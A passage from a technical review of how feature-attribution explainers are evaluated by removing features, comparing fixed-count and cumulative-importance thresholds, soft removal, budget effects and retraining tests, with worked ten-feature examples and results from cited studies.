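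*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) changes every time point whose score exceeds a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of the scores for that series. In a series of 500 points, this threshold selects 50, whether they hold 30% of the importance or 95%. The rule therefore selects a fixed share of the points, except when scores tie. If only 20 points score above zero and the rest score exactly zero, the 90th percentile is zero and the rule selects 20.

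Their random control changes the same number of points. When they set the selected points to zero in convolutional networks, the normalised change in accuracy was 0.48 for the explainer DeepLIFT, 0.16 for LIME and 0.17 for the random control. Without the control, LIME's result might have been mistaken for modest evidence of faithfulness.

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) allow a threshold set by hand or by percentile, and in their experiment they lower the percentile until the prediction changes. A percentile threshold removes a fixed share of the features only if the evaluator computes it separately for each input. A percentile computed over scores pooled across the dataset would remove more features from inputs with generally larger scores.

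The catalogue's third example, *Doctor XAvIer* (2022) by Ngai and Rudzicz, removes up to 20% of the features in order of absolute score. They chose 20% because of the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80% of an outcome comes from 20% of the causes. A cumulative threshold would instead remove features until they held 80% of the importance, so the number removed would vary.

The remaining two works apply cutoffs to individual scores. In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope and colleagues (2019) normalise the scores to add up to 1 across all nodes and both classes, then remove every node with a score above 0.01 and measure the loss of accuracy. Despite the normalisation, this cutoff behaves quite differently from a cumulative threshold. If all the scores are equal, each node in a 49-node graph scores about 0.0102 for each class, so the cutoff removes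 every node. In a 50-node graph, each score is exactly 0.01, so the cutoff removes none. A cumulative threshold of 0.8 would remove 40 nodes from either graph.

A cutoff of this kind also lets explainers remove different numbers of features. On graphs of objects in country and urban scenes, removing the nodes chosen by contrastive gradients lowered accuracy by 0.40, compared with 0.07 for those chosen by contrastive excitation backpropagation. But contrastive gradients marked about 88% of the nodes as important for at least one of the two classes, and excitation backpropagation only about 41%, so some of the gap in accuracy may reflect the number of nodes removed. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) keeps the 0.01 cutoff but multiplies the fidelity score by the share of nodes left out of the explanation, so an explainer that marks every node scores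 zero.

*Deep Interpretable Architecture for Plant Diseases Classification* (Brahimi, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2019) rescales each heat map to between 0 and 1 and erases pixels in bands of 0.1, starting with the highest scores. Erased pixels stay erased in later steps, which is perhaps why the catalogue describes the threshold as cumulative. The number of pixels in a band depends on the explainer. The paper's own method gives 13% of pixels a score above 0.9, so the first step removes a sizeable part of the image. Plain gradients give most pixels very small scores, so the early steps remove little.

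Their method achieved an average drop of 0.907 over the whole curve, compared with 0.372 for gradients. They attribute the difference to the concentration of important pixels in the top band. That may be part of the explanation, but a method that erases more pixels in its first step has an advantage even if its ranking is no better.

Fixed cutoffs are common in object localisation, where researchers turn a heat map into a box around an object and compare it with a hand-drawn one. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) notes that many papers use a cutoff of 0.2 and repeats Choe and colleagues' objection that the best value depends on the dataset, the network and the explainer. It instead tries many cutoffs and reports the best result. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which set its cutoff at 45% of the highest score, found that the best value can also differ between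 radar images. For graphs, *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that explainers produce scores on different scales. Amara and colleagues gave a similar reason for rejecting raw cutoffs in GraphFramEx.

The word "cumulative" can mislead here too. Behzadi Khormouji (2023), in *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, derives cutoffs from the cumulative distribution of a heat map's intensities, which counts every pixel equally, whether faint or bright. In the image with 500 bright pixels, the distribution's 80% point is a score of 0.01, and only those 500 pixels score higher. A cumulative-importance threshold of 80% selects 30,241 pixels.

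### Benchmarks that do add up the scores

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi used a true cumulative threshold in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), but for localisation rather than a removal test. Their rule, which they call energy thresholding, keeps the most salient pixels that together cover a chosen share of the heat map's total intensity. A box around those pixels is the predicted location of the object. They compared this rule with a fixed cutoff on rescaled scores and a cutoff at a multiple of the mean score, using about 50,000 photographs. They first tuned the threshold for each explainer and rule on separate images.

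The table gives the percentage of boxes that missed the object, for the six explainers with results under all three rules. A lower number is better.

| Explainer | Fixed cutoff | Multiple of the mean | Cumulative threshold | Best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.2 | 43.1 | 0.95 |
| Gradients | 46.0 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 0.10 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 0.60 |
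| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 42.0 | 47.0 | 0.30 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 0.55 |

Fong and Vedaldi's own method, the learned mask, ranks first with a fixed cutoff, second with the cumulative threshold and fourth with a multiple of the mean. All three columns use the same heat maps, so the change in rank comes entirely from how each rule selects a region from the scores.

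The last column is more of a problem for anyone who wants to use one τ for all explainers, because gradients did best when the selected pixels held 10% of the total intensity, and the learned mask did best at 95%. This may be because gradients scatter small scores over the whole image, so with a high τ the box would cover nearly everything, while a learned mask is close to zero outside one region. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) later followed a similar protocol but selected a percentage of the pixels, whereas Fong and Vedaldi had used a percentage of the intensity.

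Tuning τ for each explainer is reasonable in localisation, because the hand-drawn boxes provide a correct answer to tune against. A deletion test has no such answer, so if evaluators picked the τ that gave each explainer the largest drop, they would mostly reward explainers for removing more of the input.

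## How the two rules rank the same explanations

Under a cumulative threshold, the number of features perturbed depends on how each attribution distributes its scores. Spreading the scores more evenly means more features are perturbed, so an explainer can get a larger drop this way even if nobody tunes τ in its favour. A fixed count prevents this but misses other faults. A hypothetical model with ten features shows both effects.

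The model's output is the sum of the contributions of the features present, which is 0 for a blank input and 1.00 for the full input. Explainer T's scores are the true contributions. Explainer A ranks the features correctly but gives feature 1 a score of 0.80, when its true contribution is 0.30. Explainer B gives all ten features similar scores and ranks them in the wrong order (1, 4, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10). Some of B's scores look tied in the table below because they are rounded to two decimal places, but the unrounded scores all differ and follow this ranking.

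| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (true contributions) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A (concentrated) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B (diffuse) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With k = 3, the evaluator removes features 1, 2 and 3 for both T and A, and features 1, 4 and 5 for B. With τ = 0.8, T reaches the threshold with five features (their scores add up to exactly 0.80), A with one, and B with eight.

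| | T | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3: features selected | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| k = 3: deletion drop (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| k = 3: retention drop (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| τ = 0.8: features selected | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| τ = 0.8: deletion drop (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| τ = 0.8: retention drop (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The fixed count correctly puts B last, but it doesn't separate T from A. No other k would either, because T and A rank the features identically if the software breaks ties in feature order.

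The cumulative threshold does separate them. A's scores attribute 80% of the output to feature 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.30. But the threshold also puts B first, although B has the worst feature order of the three. The ranking is also B, T, A at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9.

The retention test doesn't reveal the problem. In an additive model, the output loses exactly what the removed features contributed, so the deletion and retention drops for the same selection always add up to 1.00. The attribution that scores best on one test therefore also scores best on the other.

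### Why diffuse attributions have an advantage

B wins because of the number of features it removes. Ten nearly equal scores in random order, produced without using the model, would also lead to the removal of eight features, and the average drop would be 0.80, the same as for the exact attribution. Even nearly equal scores in exactly the reverse order would remove features 3 to 10 and cause a drop of 0.50, which is more than A gets with the correct order.

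An explainer can gain the same advantage without changing its ranking. If T took the square root of each score, the rule would remove seven features instead of five, and the drop would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. If T squared each score, the rule would remove three features, and the drop would fall to 0.65. The true contributions are less evenly spread than the square roots and more evenly spread than the squares, but the square roots get the best result.

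The threshold is only partly responsible. B's top eight features hold 83% of its total score, but removing them lowers the output by 94%, so B's scores understate the effect of those features. This gap would count as an error in a test of whether the two percentages match, but it counts as a success in an ordinary deletion test, where a larger drop is always better.

The same problem arises with soft masks on graphs, which give each node a weight instead of keeping or dropping it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, warns that a uniform mask can score high on faithfulness because it amounts to using the whole input as the explanation. It therefore recommends considering faithfulness together with sparsity, measured by the entropy of the scores, −Σ p ln p, where p is each node's share of the total. Lower entropy means a more concentrated explanation.

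In the ten-feature example, the entropies are 0.86 for A, 1.99 for T and 2.30 for B, which is almost exactly the maximum for ten features. Reporting these entropies would warn readers about B but wouldn't rank the three explanations. A has the best sparsity, B has the largest drop, and T comes second on both.

### Subtracting the effect of random removal

An evaluator can try to cancel the advantage of a larger budget with size-matched random removal, a control that removes equally many features chosen at random. In the example, the average feature contributes 0.10, so removing n random features lowers the output by 0.10 × n on average. The evaluator then has to decide how to compare the two drops:

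| At τ = 0.8 | T | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop for the selected features | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Average drop for equally many random features | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.18 |
| Random sets that do at least as well | 1.2% | 10% | 2.2% |

B loses first place under all three comparisons, but the rest of the order varies. The difference gives the order T, A, B, and the ratio gives A, T, B. The percentage of random sets that match or beat the selected set gives T, B, A.

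The difference looks like the best repair because it puts T first and B last, but it puts B last because of B's budget, not its faulty order. B's eight features are the eight with the largest contributions, so a perfect ranking would also get 0.14 with a budget of eight.

The difference can also be higher for less accurate scores. It rises as long as each additional feature contributes more than the average of 0.10, and it peaks at 0.35 with three or four features. Squaring T's scores would make them less accurate, but it would also cut T's budget from five features to three and raise the difference from 0.30 to 0.35.

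The ratio has a stronger bias towards small budgets. It equals the average contribution of the removed features divided by the average contribution of all features, so adding a feature weaker than those already selected lowers it. An explainer gets the highest ratio by putting nearly all its score on one important feature, as A does. The ratio is also unstable when random removal barely changes the output, because the denominator is then close to zero.

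With a fixed count, the control does not change the ranking. Every explainer removes three features, so the evaluator subtracts the same 0.30 from each drop and gets 0.35 for T and A and 0.15 for B. The control still helps show how much the explainers achieve. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image models, subtracts a random map's score from the real map's score on every image. For its unpruned model, the real map's insertion score was 0.599 and the random map's was 0.394, so a map with no information about which pixels mattered achieved about two thirds of the raw score.

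Evaluators should average the control over many random draws. In the example, a single random set of five features can lower the output by 0.20 to 0.80. Using only one draw could easily reverse the ranking of two explainers on an input, although the noise averages out over a large dataset.

### Giving every explainer the same budget

A simpler fix is to remove the same number of features for every explainer on a given input, while letting that number vary between inputs. *FlowX* (2022), which explains graph models through the paths that information takes, compares methods only at similar sparsity because larger explanations tend to do better on both deletion and retention. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) matches the number of tokens in other types of explanation to the number in the top spans, as in the correction described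 earlier, and also covers explanations made of pairs of tokens.

In the ten-feature example, the result of this approach depends on whose budget the evaluator uses. With T's budget of five, T and A get 0.80 and B gets 0.70. With A's budget of one, all three get 0.30, and with B's budget of eight, all three get 0.94. B's wrong order lowers its score only under T's budget, and in practice nobody knows which explainer is T. Matching the budgets also makes T and A indistinguishable again, which removes the one advantage the cumulative threshold had over a fixed count.

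### Comparing the drop with the promised share

If an attribution assigns 80% of the importance to a set of features, removing that set should arguably remove 80% of the output. The evaluator can therefore score each explainer by the distance between the drop and τ, with zero as the best score. This gives 0.00 for T, 0.14 for B and 0.50 for A. Using the share of importance that the selected features actually hold instead of τ would be slightly fairer. That share is 0.83 for B, which reduces its distance to 0.11.

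The distance penalises both exaggerated and flattened scores, so squaring T's scores or taking their square roots no longer helps. But it is a weak test of order, because nearly equal scores in random order would have an average distance of about 0.10 from τ, which is better than B's result. An evaluator using the distance would still need a fixed-count test to check the ranking.

The distance also makes sense only for explainers whose scores should add up to the change in output, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Attention weights add up to 1, but they weren't designed as shares of the output. A large distance would show that they are poor shares, but it would be little evidence about whether they pick out the right words. Sarpong and Commey make a related objection to using the total as a test of faithfulness. Explainers that guarantee the correct total pass automatically, and the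 others lose points for lacking that guarantee. The distance at τ = 0.8 is a harder test because a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct partial sum.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, ran a version of this comparison on six explainers and three types of neural network. They removed the highest-scored time points and computed two shares:

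- The share of the total positive score that the removed points held.
- The drop in output as a share of the drop after removing every point with a positive score.

When the model is additive and the attribution is exact, the two shares are equal at every budget. None of the six explainers achieved this. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work better as a ranking than as measures of relative importance, so a point with 10% of the score doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. They trained the networks on partly randomised series, which makes it less likely that unfamiliar inputs caused the mismatch.

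Their comparison is visual and doesn't give each explainer a single number. It still shows a serious problem for cumulative thresholds, which treat the scores as shares of total importance. If those shares are unreliable, so is the number of features the rule selects.

### When features interact

Real models are rarely additive. *CID* (2025), which introduces an explainer based on counterfactual examples, notes that interactions and correlations between features can make the predicted probability rise as well as fall when features are removed. Two changes to the ten-feature model show how interactions affect the rankings.

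Suppose that features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, like "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier film review, so the model adds 0.50 if at least one is present. Alternatively, suppose that they work only together, like "not" and "bad", so the model adds 0.50 only if both are present. In both cases, the other eight features contribute as before and the three attributions stay the same. SHAP would give features 1 and 2 a score of 0.25 each in both models, so the selected sets would be the same as for T.

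| Deletion results (T / A / B) | No interaction | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3: drop | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.65 |
| τ = 0.8: drop | 0.80 / 0.30 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.00 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.50 / 0.94 |
| τ = 0.8: drop minus random removal | 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.44 / −0.05 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.35 / 0.05 |

B has the largest drop under the cumulative threshold in all three models, so its advantage doesn't depend on additivity. The other results vary more across the models. If both features are needed, the fixed count can no longer detect B's faulty order, because removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by the full 0.50. A retention test with k = 3 would detect it, since B keeps feature 1 without feature 2 and the output falls by 0.85, compared with 0.35 for T and A.

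Subtracting random removal no longer reliably favours T. If either feature alone is enough, A does worse than random because it removes feature 1 and leaves its substitute in place. If both are needed, A comes first because removing one of them has the largest possible effect for a budget of one.

Interactions within the networks, rather than errors in the explainers, may also account for some of the mismatch that Turbé and colleagues observed. SHAP gives feature 1 a 25% share in both of the modified models, but removing it leaves the output unchanged in one and lowers it by half in the other. When a model has interactions, no single list of scores can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features.

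### Evidence from soft removal tests

No published study appears to have applied both a fixed count and a cumulative threshold to the same attributions in a removal test. Shanklin and colleagues say the most common way to turn scores into a set is to select the k highest-scored features, and they use only that rule.

Conti and colleagues define both rules but use them on different data. They used a fixed count where they had a reference set of relevant features, such as sex and ticket class for survival on the Titanic, and a cumulative threshold of τ = 0.8 where they had none. They compare the selected sets with each other or with a reference, and never remove the features from an input. Fong and Vedaldi applied several rules to the same heat maps in their localisation study, but the alternatives to the cumulative threshold were cutoffs on individual scores.

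The closest experimental evidence comes from soft removal, which, like a cumulative-importance threshold, uses the sizes of the scores to determine how much of the input changes. Zhao and Aletras (2023) introduced it in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* because ordinary tests do not use those sizes.

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Zhao and Aletras set some of those numbers to zero at random. In their deletion test, Soft-NC, the probability that a number becomes zero equals the word's score. In their retention test, Soft-NS, the score is the probability that the number survives. They then express the result relative to a blank input:

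Soft-NC = drop after soft removal / drop for the blank input

Soft-NS = 1 − drop after soft retention / drop for the blank input

Higher is better for both, and negative drops count as zero.

One check of the tests measured how often each scored a real explanation above a random one, using five explainers and four text datasets. Ordinary deletion, averaged over several fixed shares, did so 39% of the time, and Soft-NC 53%. For retention, the ordinary test did so 35% of the time and the soft test 46%. The low figures may partly reflect ties, which are likely when every rise in confidence counts as zero. The soft tests did better in most comparisons but were hardly reliable, and the procedure did not ensure that real and random explanations changed equal amounts of text.

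Huang and Chan investigated this last problem in large language models. They keep or remove whole words, so the expected number of words kept in the retention test is simply the sum of the scores. On IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the uncorrected test gave these results:

| Explainer | Expected words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
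| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of eight. The two explainers that kept the most words took the top two places and the two that kept the fewest came last, so the ranking is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness.

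The soft deletion test ranks the explanations in the ten-feature example in the same order as the cumulative threshold. When scores are divided by the highest one, as software often does, the test removes an average of 8.3 features for B, 3.3 for T and 1.25 for A. The expected drops are 0.89, 0.58 and 0.33, respectively. Diffuse attributions therefore have an advantage under both methods, although soft deletion removes features at random and the cumulative threshold selects them by rank.

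#### Raising the scores to a power

Huang and Chan's correction, as mentioned earlier, raises each attribution's scores to a power α that brings their average to a common target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π,

where s₁ to s_m are the scores of the m words. Scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, for example, have an average of 0.29. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average rises to 0.45. A program finds the right α separately for each attribution. The order of the words doesn't change, and every explainer now keeps the same expected number of words in the retention test, or removes the same expected number in the deletion test.

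The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST2), yes/no questions about passages (BoolQ), questions about stories (TellMeWhy) and Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio). They also included a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the shift in the model's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of the probability of one class. Each explainer's final score summarises its results at 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

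The correction nearly reversed the retention ranking on IMDb. With both smaller models, random scores fell to last place among nine explainers, while attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom to the top two places. The corrected scores cover many values of π and the original scores cover only a single setting, so the correction may not explain the whole reversal. But a change this large suggests that the original ranking mainly reflected how many words each explainer kept.

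The corrected deletion test is less convincing. On SST2, it ranked random scores first of nine with one of the two smaller models and second with the other. Huang and Chan write that random attributions perform poorly under their corrected tests, but this is true mainly of the retention test. Their ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which change 5% of the tokens at each step and count changed predictions, did better. Both ranked random scores last or second to last on average across the three classification datasets, with both models. Equal budgets remove one source of error, but a test that uses them can still rank a useless explanation highly.

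Grad-ELLM had the best average in the corrected deletion test with all three models, but its lead also calls for some caution. For each dataset, Huang and Chan used Grad-ELLM's results on the same kind of test to choose how many of the model's layers it uses. With one of the smaller models, its lead also depends on BoolQ. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing would have the highest average and Grad-ELLM would come fourth. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ and less than 1 on each of the other datasets. Scores can exceed 1 because partly removed text can shift the model's predictions further than a blank input does.

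The correction also depends on the scale of the original scores. With π = 0.5, the soft deletion test removes an average of five of the ten features in the example for every explainer. If each explainer's scores are divided by its highest score, the expected drops are 0.70 for T, 0.65 for A and 0.64 for B, so the exact attribution ranks first. If the scores add up to 1 instead, as in the original table, the expected drops are 0.59 for T, 0.64 for A and 0.51 for B, so the exaggerated attribution ranks first. The ranking changes because raising scores to a power doesn't undo an earlier multiplication. Evaluators therefore need to put all attributions on the same scale before applying the correction, and to report which scale they used.

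## How rankings change with the number of features removed

Removing the same number of features for every explainer still leaves open what that number should be. Increasing it usually changes every score, because the model loses more of its input. This doesn't affect the comparison if the explainers stay in the same order, but sometimes the order changes.

### A reversal with four features

Shanklin and colleagues built a small model to show that deletion and retention tests can disagree, and the same model shows how much can depend on k. Its output is 20 for the full input and zero when only one feature is left. Removing just feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They compared three attributions at k = 2, and the results for k = 1 and k = 3 follow from their numbers:

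| Features, from most to least important | Deletion drop, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2 | 19 | 20 |

The best attribution at k = 1 is the worst at k = 2, and all three tie at k = 3. This is mainly because features 3 and 4 are largely redundant with each other. Removing either one barely changes the output, but removing both lowers it by 19. The ranking also changes in the retention test, where the drops, in the order of the table, are 19, 13 and 14 at k = 2, and 1, 1 and 3 at k = 3 (lower is better).

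Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should justify such choices by the purpose of the explanation. This helps when the purpose determines how many features the explanation should include. For example, a lender that must list a set number of reasons for refusing a loan can justify testing that number of features, but a heat map of a photograph has no set number to test.

### Nine budgets on two image models

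Researchers rarely report how well rankings agree when different numbers of features are removed, but some publish enough results for readers to work it out. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues tested six gradient-based explainers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the transformer SwinT. In their retention test, they removed the lowest-scored pixels, retrained only the classifier's final layer on the altered images and measured the classifier's accuracy.

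The longer 2025 version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* gives the accuracy at every budget from 10% to 90%. These are some of the results for SwinT, in per cent (higher is better):

| Explainer | 10% removed | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 75.8 | 68.5 | 65.4 | 42.9 |
| Expected gradients | 75.2 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 19.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 74.0 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 9.9 |
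| Gradient × input | 72.8 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 9.2 |
| Random scores | 72.3 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 8.0 |
| Gradients | 67.8 | 43.3 | 26.5 | 7.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.1 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 27.3 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranks last of the six explainers when 10% of features are removed and second when 90% are removed. It does worse than random scores up to 50% and better from 60%. The standard deviations over repeated runs are below 0.3 percentage points, so variation between runs can't explain the change in rank.

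The rank correlation with the order at a 10% budget is 1.00 up to 50%, then falls to 0.94 at 60%, 0.66 at 70% and 80%, and 0.43 at 90%. For ResNet50, it is also 1.00 up to 50% but falls only to 0.83 at 90%.

The ranking changes only because SmoothGrad moves. Within each model, the other five explainers keep the same order at all nine budgets, though that order differs slightly between the two models. Without SmoothGrad in the benchmark, a reader would have concluded that the budget hardly matters.

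The likely reason is that SmoothGrad gives strongly negative scores to pixels that are important for classification. The retention test removes those pixels first because it starts with the lowest scores. Another test by Cai and colleagues supports this. When they removed the 10% of pixels with the largest absolute scores, SwinT's accuracy fell to 58.7%, only slightly below the 60.1% after removing the 10% with the lowest signed scores. Random removal left accuracy at 72.3%. At a budget of 90%, only the pixels with the most positive scores remain, and these seem to be useful for classification.

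Rankings also change with the budget when the features with the largest absolute scores are removed first. On SwinT, integrated gradients does worse than expected gradients, plain gradients and gradient × input when 10% of features are removed, but better than all three at 90%. Plain gradients beat random removal at 10% but do clearly worse than it from 30% onwards. If a paper reported only one of these budgets, its conclusion about whether plain gradients work could depend on which one it chose.

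### Time series whose classes respond differently

A single ranking can also hide differences between classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five explainers on four datasets with two neural networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. They removed time points in steps of 2%, up to 50% of the series, once from the highest attribution score down and once from the lowest up. Their degradation score is the average gap between the model's outputs under the two orders. It is positive if removing the supposedly important points first does more damage.

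On the FordA dataset, with InceptionTime and zeros as replacements, feature occlusion scored 0.205. Integrated gradients scored 0.173, Gradient SHAP 0.149, SmoothGrad 0.051 and plain gradients −0.096. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the gap between the two classes from each score. They had sampled equally many series from each class, so what remains is simply the lower of the two class scores:

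(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = min(a, b).

Four of the five explainers score within 0.001 of zero on their weaker class, so their places in the ranking come almost entirely from the other class. Feature occlusion, for example, scores −0.001 on its weaker class, which implies a score of about 0.41 on the other.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with one class. If a model associates zeros with class 0, for example, a series it already assigns to class 0 will stay in that class however many points the evaluator replaces with zeros. The same explainers could therefore get different average scores on a dataset with a different mix of classes.

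They report averages over all budgets, so their results don't show whether the order of the explainers changed with the budget. They stopped at 50% of features because the lower-ranked half typically has little effect on the prediction. That may be true of their data, but on SwinT, SmoothGrad began to overtake other explainers only after 50%.

In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used artificial data, which let them match the number of features removed to the true number of relevant features. They hid one pattern, such as a sine wave, in 150 time points of noise and removed as many points as the pattern covered. They also measured how well each attribution located the pattern, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

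In one dataset, the wave covered 60 points in both classes but was twice as high in class 1. With ResNet and noise as the replacement, they obtained these results:

| Explainer | Degradation score, class 0 / class 1 | Location score, class 0 / class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 / −0.072 | 0.170 / 0.262 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.334 / 0.229 | 0.308 / 0.681 |
| Gradients | 0.266 / 0.083 | 0.219 / 0.357 |

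Integrated gradients has the best degradation score for class 0 and the worst for class 1, although both classes have the same budget. It has the worst location score for both classes. Across all eight datasets, the average correlation between degradation and location scores ranges from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

Knowing the right number of features is therefore not enough to get a reliable ranking. The location score is also imperfect, because a network may need only part of the wave. In four of the datasets, the pattern covers 30 points in one class and 60 in the other, so comparing the classes also means comparing different numbers of removed points.

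### Earlier tests on tables and text

Ancona and colleagues had already made the number of removed features part of the test in 2018. Their measure, sensitivity-n, tests whether the scores of any n features add up to the drop in output from removing them together. In practice, it works much like faithfulness correlation, computed separately for each n.

The best explainer can depend on n even in a very simple model. In the earlier model where either feature 1 or feature 2 is enough, SHAP gives each feature a score of 0.25. Occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop in output when it alone is removed, gives both a score of zero. If the evaluator removes only feature 1, the output stays the same, so occlusion's score is correct and SHAP's is too high. If the evaluator removes both features, the output falls by 0.50, which matches the sum of SHAP's scores but not the sum of occlusion's.

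In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking of four reference inputs for integrated gradients changed with the number of features altered. Using one neural network on Spambase, a spam-detection dataset, they slightly altered the k highest-scored features and measured the change in the prediction. References from the opposite class ranked first for k up to 11, a sample of the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger k.

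The four attributions came from a single explainer, so the result is weaker evidence about how different explainers rank. It still shows that the choice of k can change which configuration of an explainer scores best. Barr and colleagues also note that there is no theory for choosing k.

For text, Zhao and Aletras varied the share of words removed or kept in ordinary tests, using the same explainers and datasets as in their study of soft removal. Scores on both the deletion and retention tests tended to rise with the share (they had rescaled retention so that higher is better). They say the explainers followed similar patterns, but don't report whether the explainers' ranking changed.

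The deletion and retention curves lay close together or overlapped on the short film review sentences and news articles, but behaved differently on the two datasets of much longer texts. For medical abstracts, the deletion score depended less on the share removed. Zhao and Aletras suggest that removing 2% of a 300-word text, or six words, may already take out everything relevant to the task.

They also repeated their comparison with random explanations at one budget at a time. On the short texts, real explanations beat random ones more often as the share of selected words grew, but then less often, because a large enough random selection also contains the important words. On the reading-comprehension texts, keeping or removing 30% of the words gave higher scores than 20% but separated real from random explanations less well. Choosing the budget with the highest scores may therefore make the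 test less informative.

Very small shares cause a different problem on short texts. In an 18-word review, 1% is 0.18 words and 5% is 0.9 words, so software that rounds up selects the same single word for both.

### Three reasons for a changed ranking

The ranking of explainers can change with the number of features removed, k, because explainers can be accurate about different parts of the feature order. In the additive ten-feature model from the previous section, suppose one explainer ranks the three strongest features correctly and reverses the rest (1, 2, 3, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4), while another reverses the top four and ranks the rest correctly (4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10). The first explainer scores higher at k = 3, with a drop of 0.65 against 0.45, but lower at k = 5, with 0.71 against 0.80. Both rankings are correct for their value of k. A reader who sees only the top three features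 should prefer the first explainer because it gets those right.

Redundant features can change the ranking of explainers even when nothing is wrong with the explanations. An explainer that puts two interchangeable features at the top gets no credit until both are removed, while one that starts with a weaker but irreplaceable feature gets credit as soon as that feature is removed. Repeated words often have this effect in text. One medical abstract that Zhao and Aletras examined mentions the drug aliskiren many times, so the name is still available to a model after an evaluator masks several mentions.

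Removing many features can also make inputs so unnatural that the ranking reflects the model's output on strange inputs, and that output often favours one class. Baer and colleagues' results for FordA fit this pattern but don't prove it.

### Removing features and retraining the model

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), a test designed to deal with the unnatural inputs that removing features creates. The evaluator computes attributions for the training and test data, removes the same share of top-scored features from every input, then trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated this for shares from 10% to 90%. A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better explainer. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, a fall is no longer due to the inputs being unfamiliar.

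According to Cai and colleagues, many popular explainers did no better than random on the test. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the explainers or the test.

#### Information in the shape of the gap

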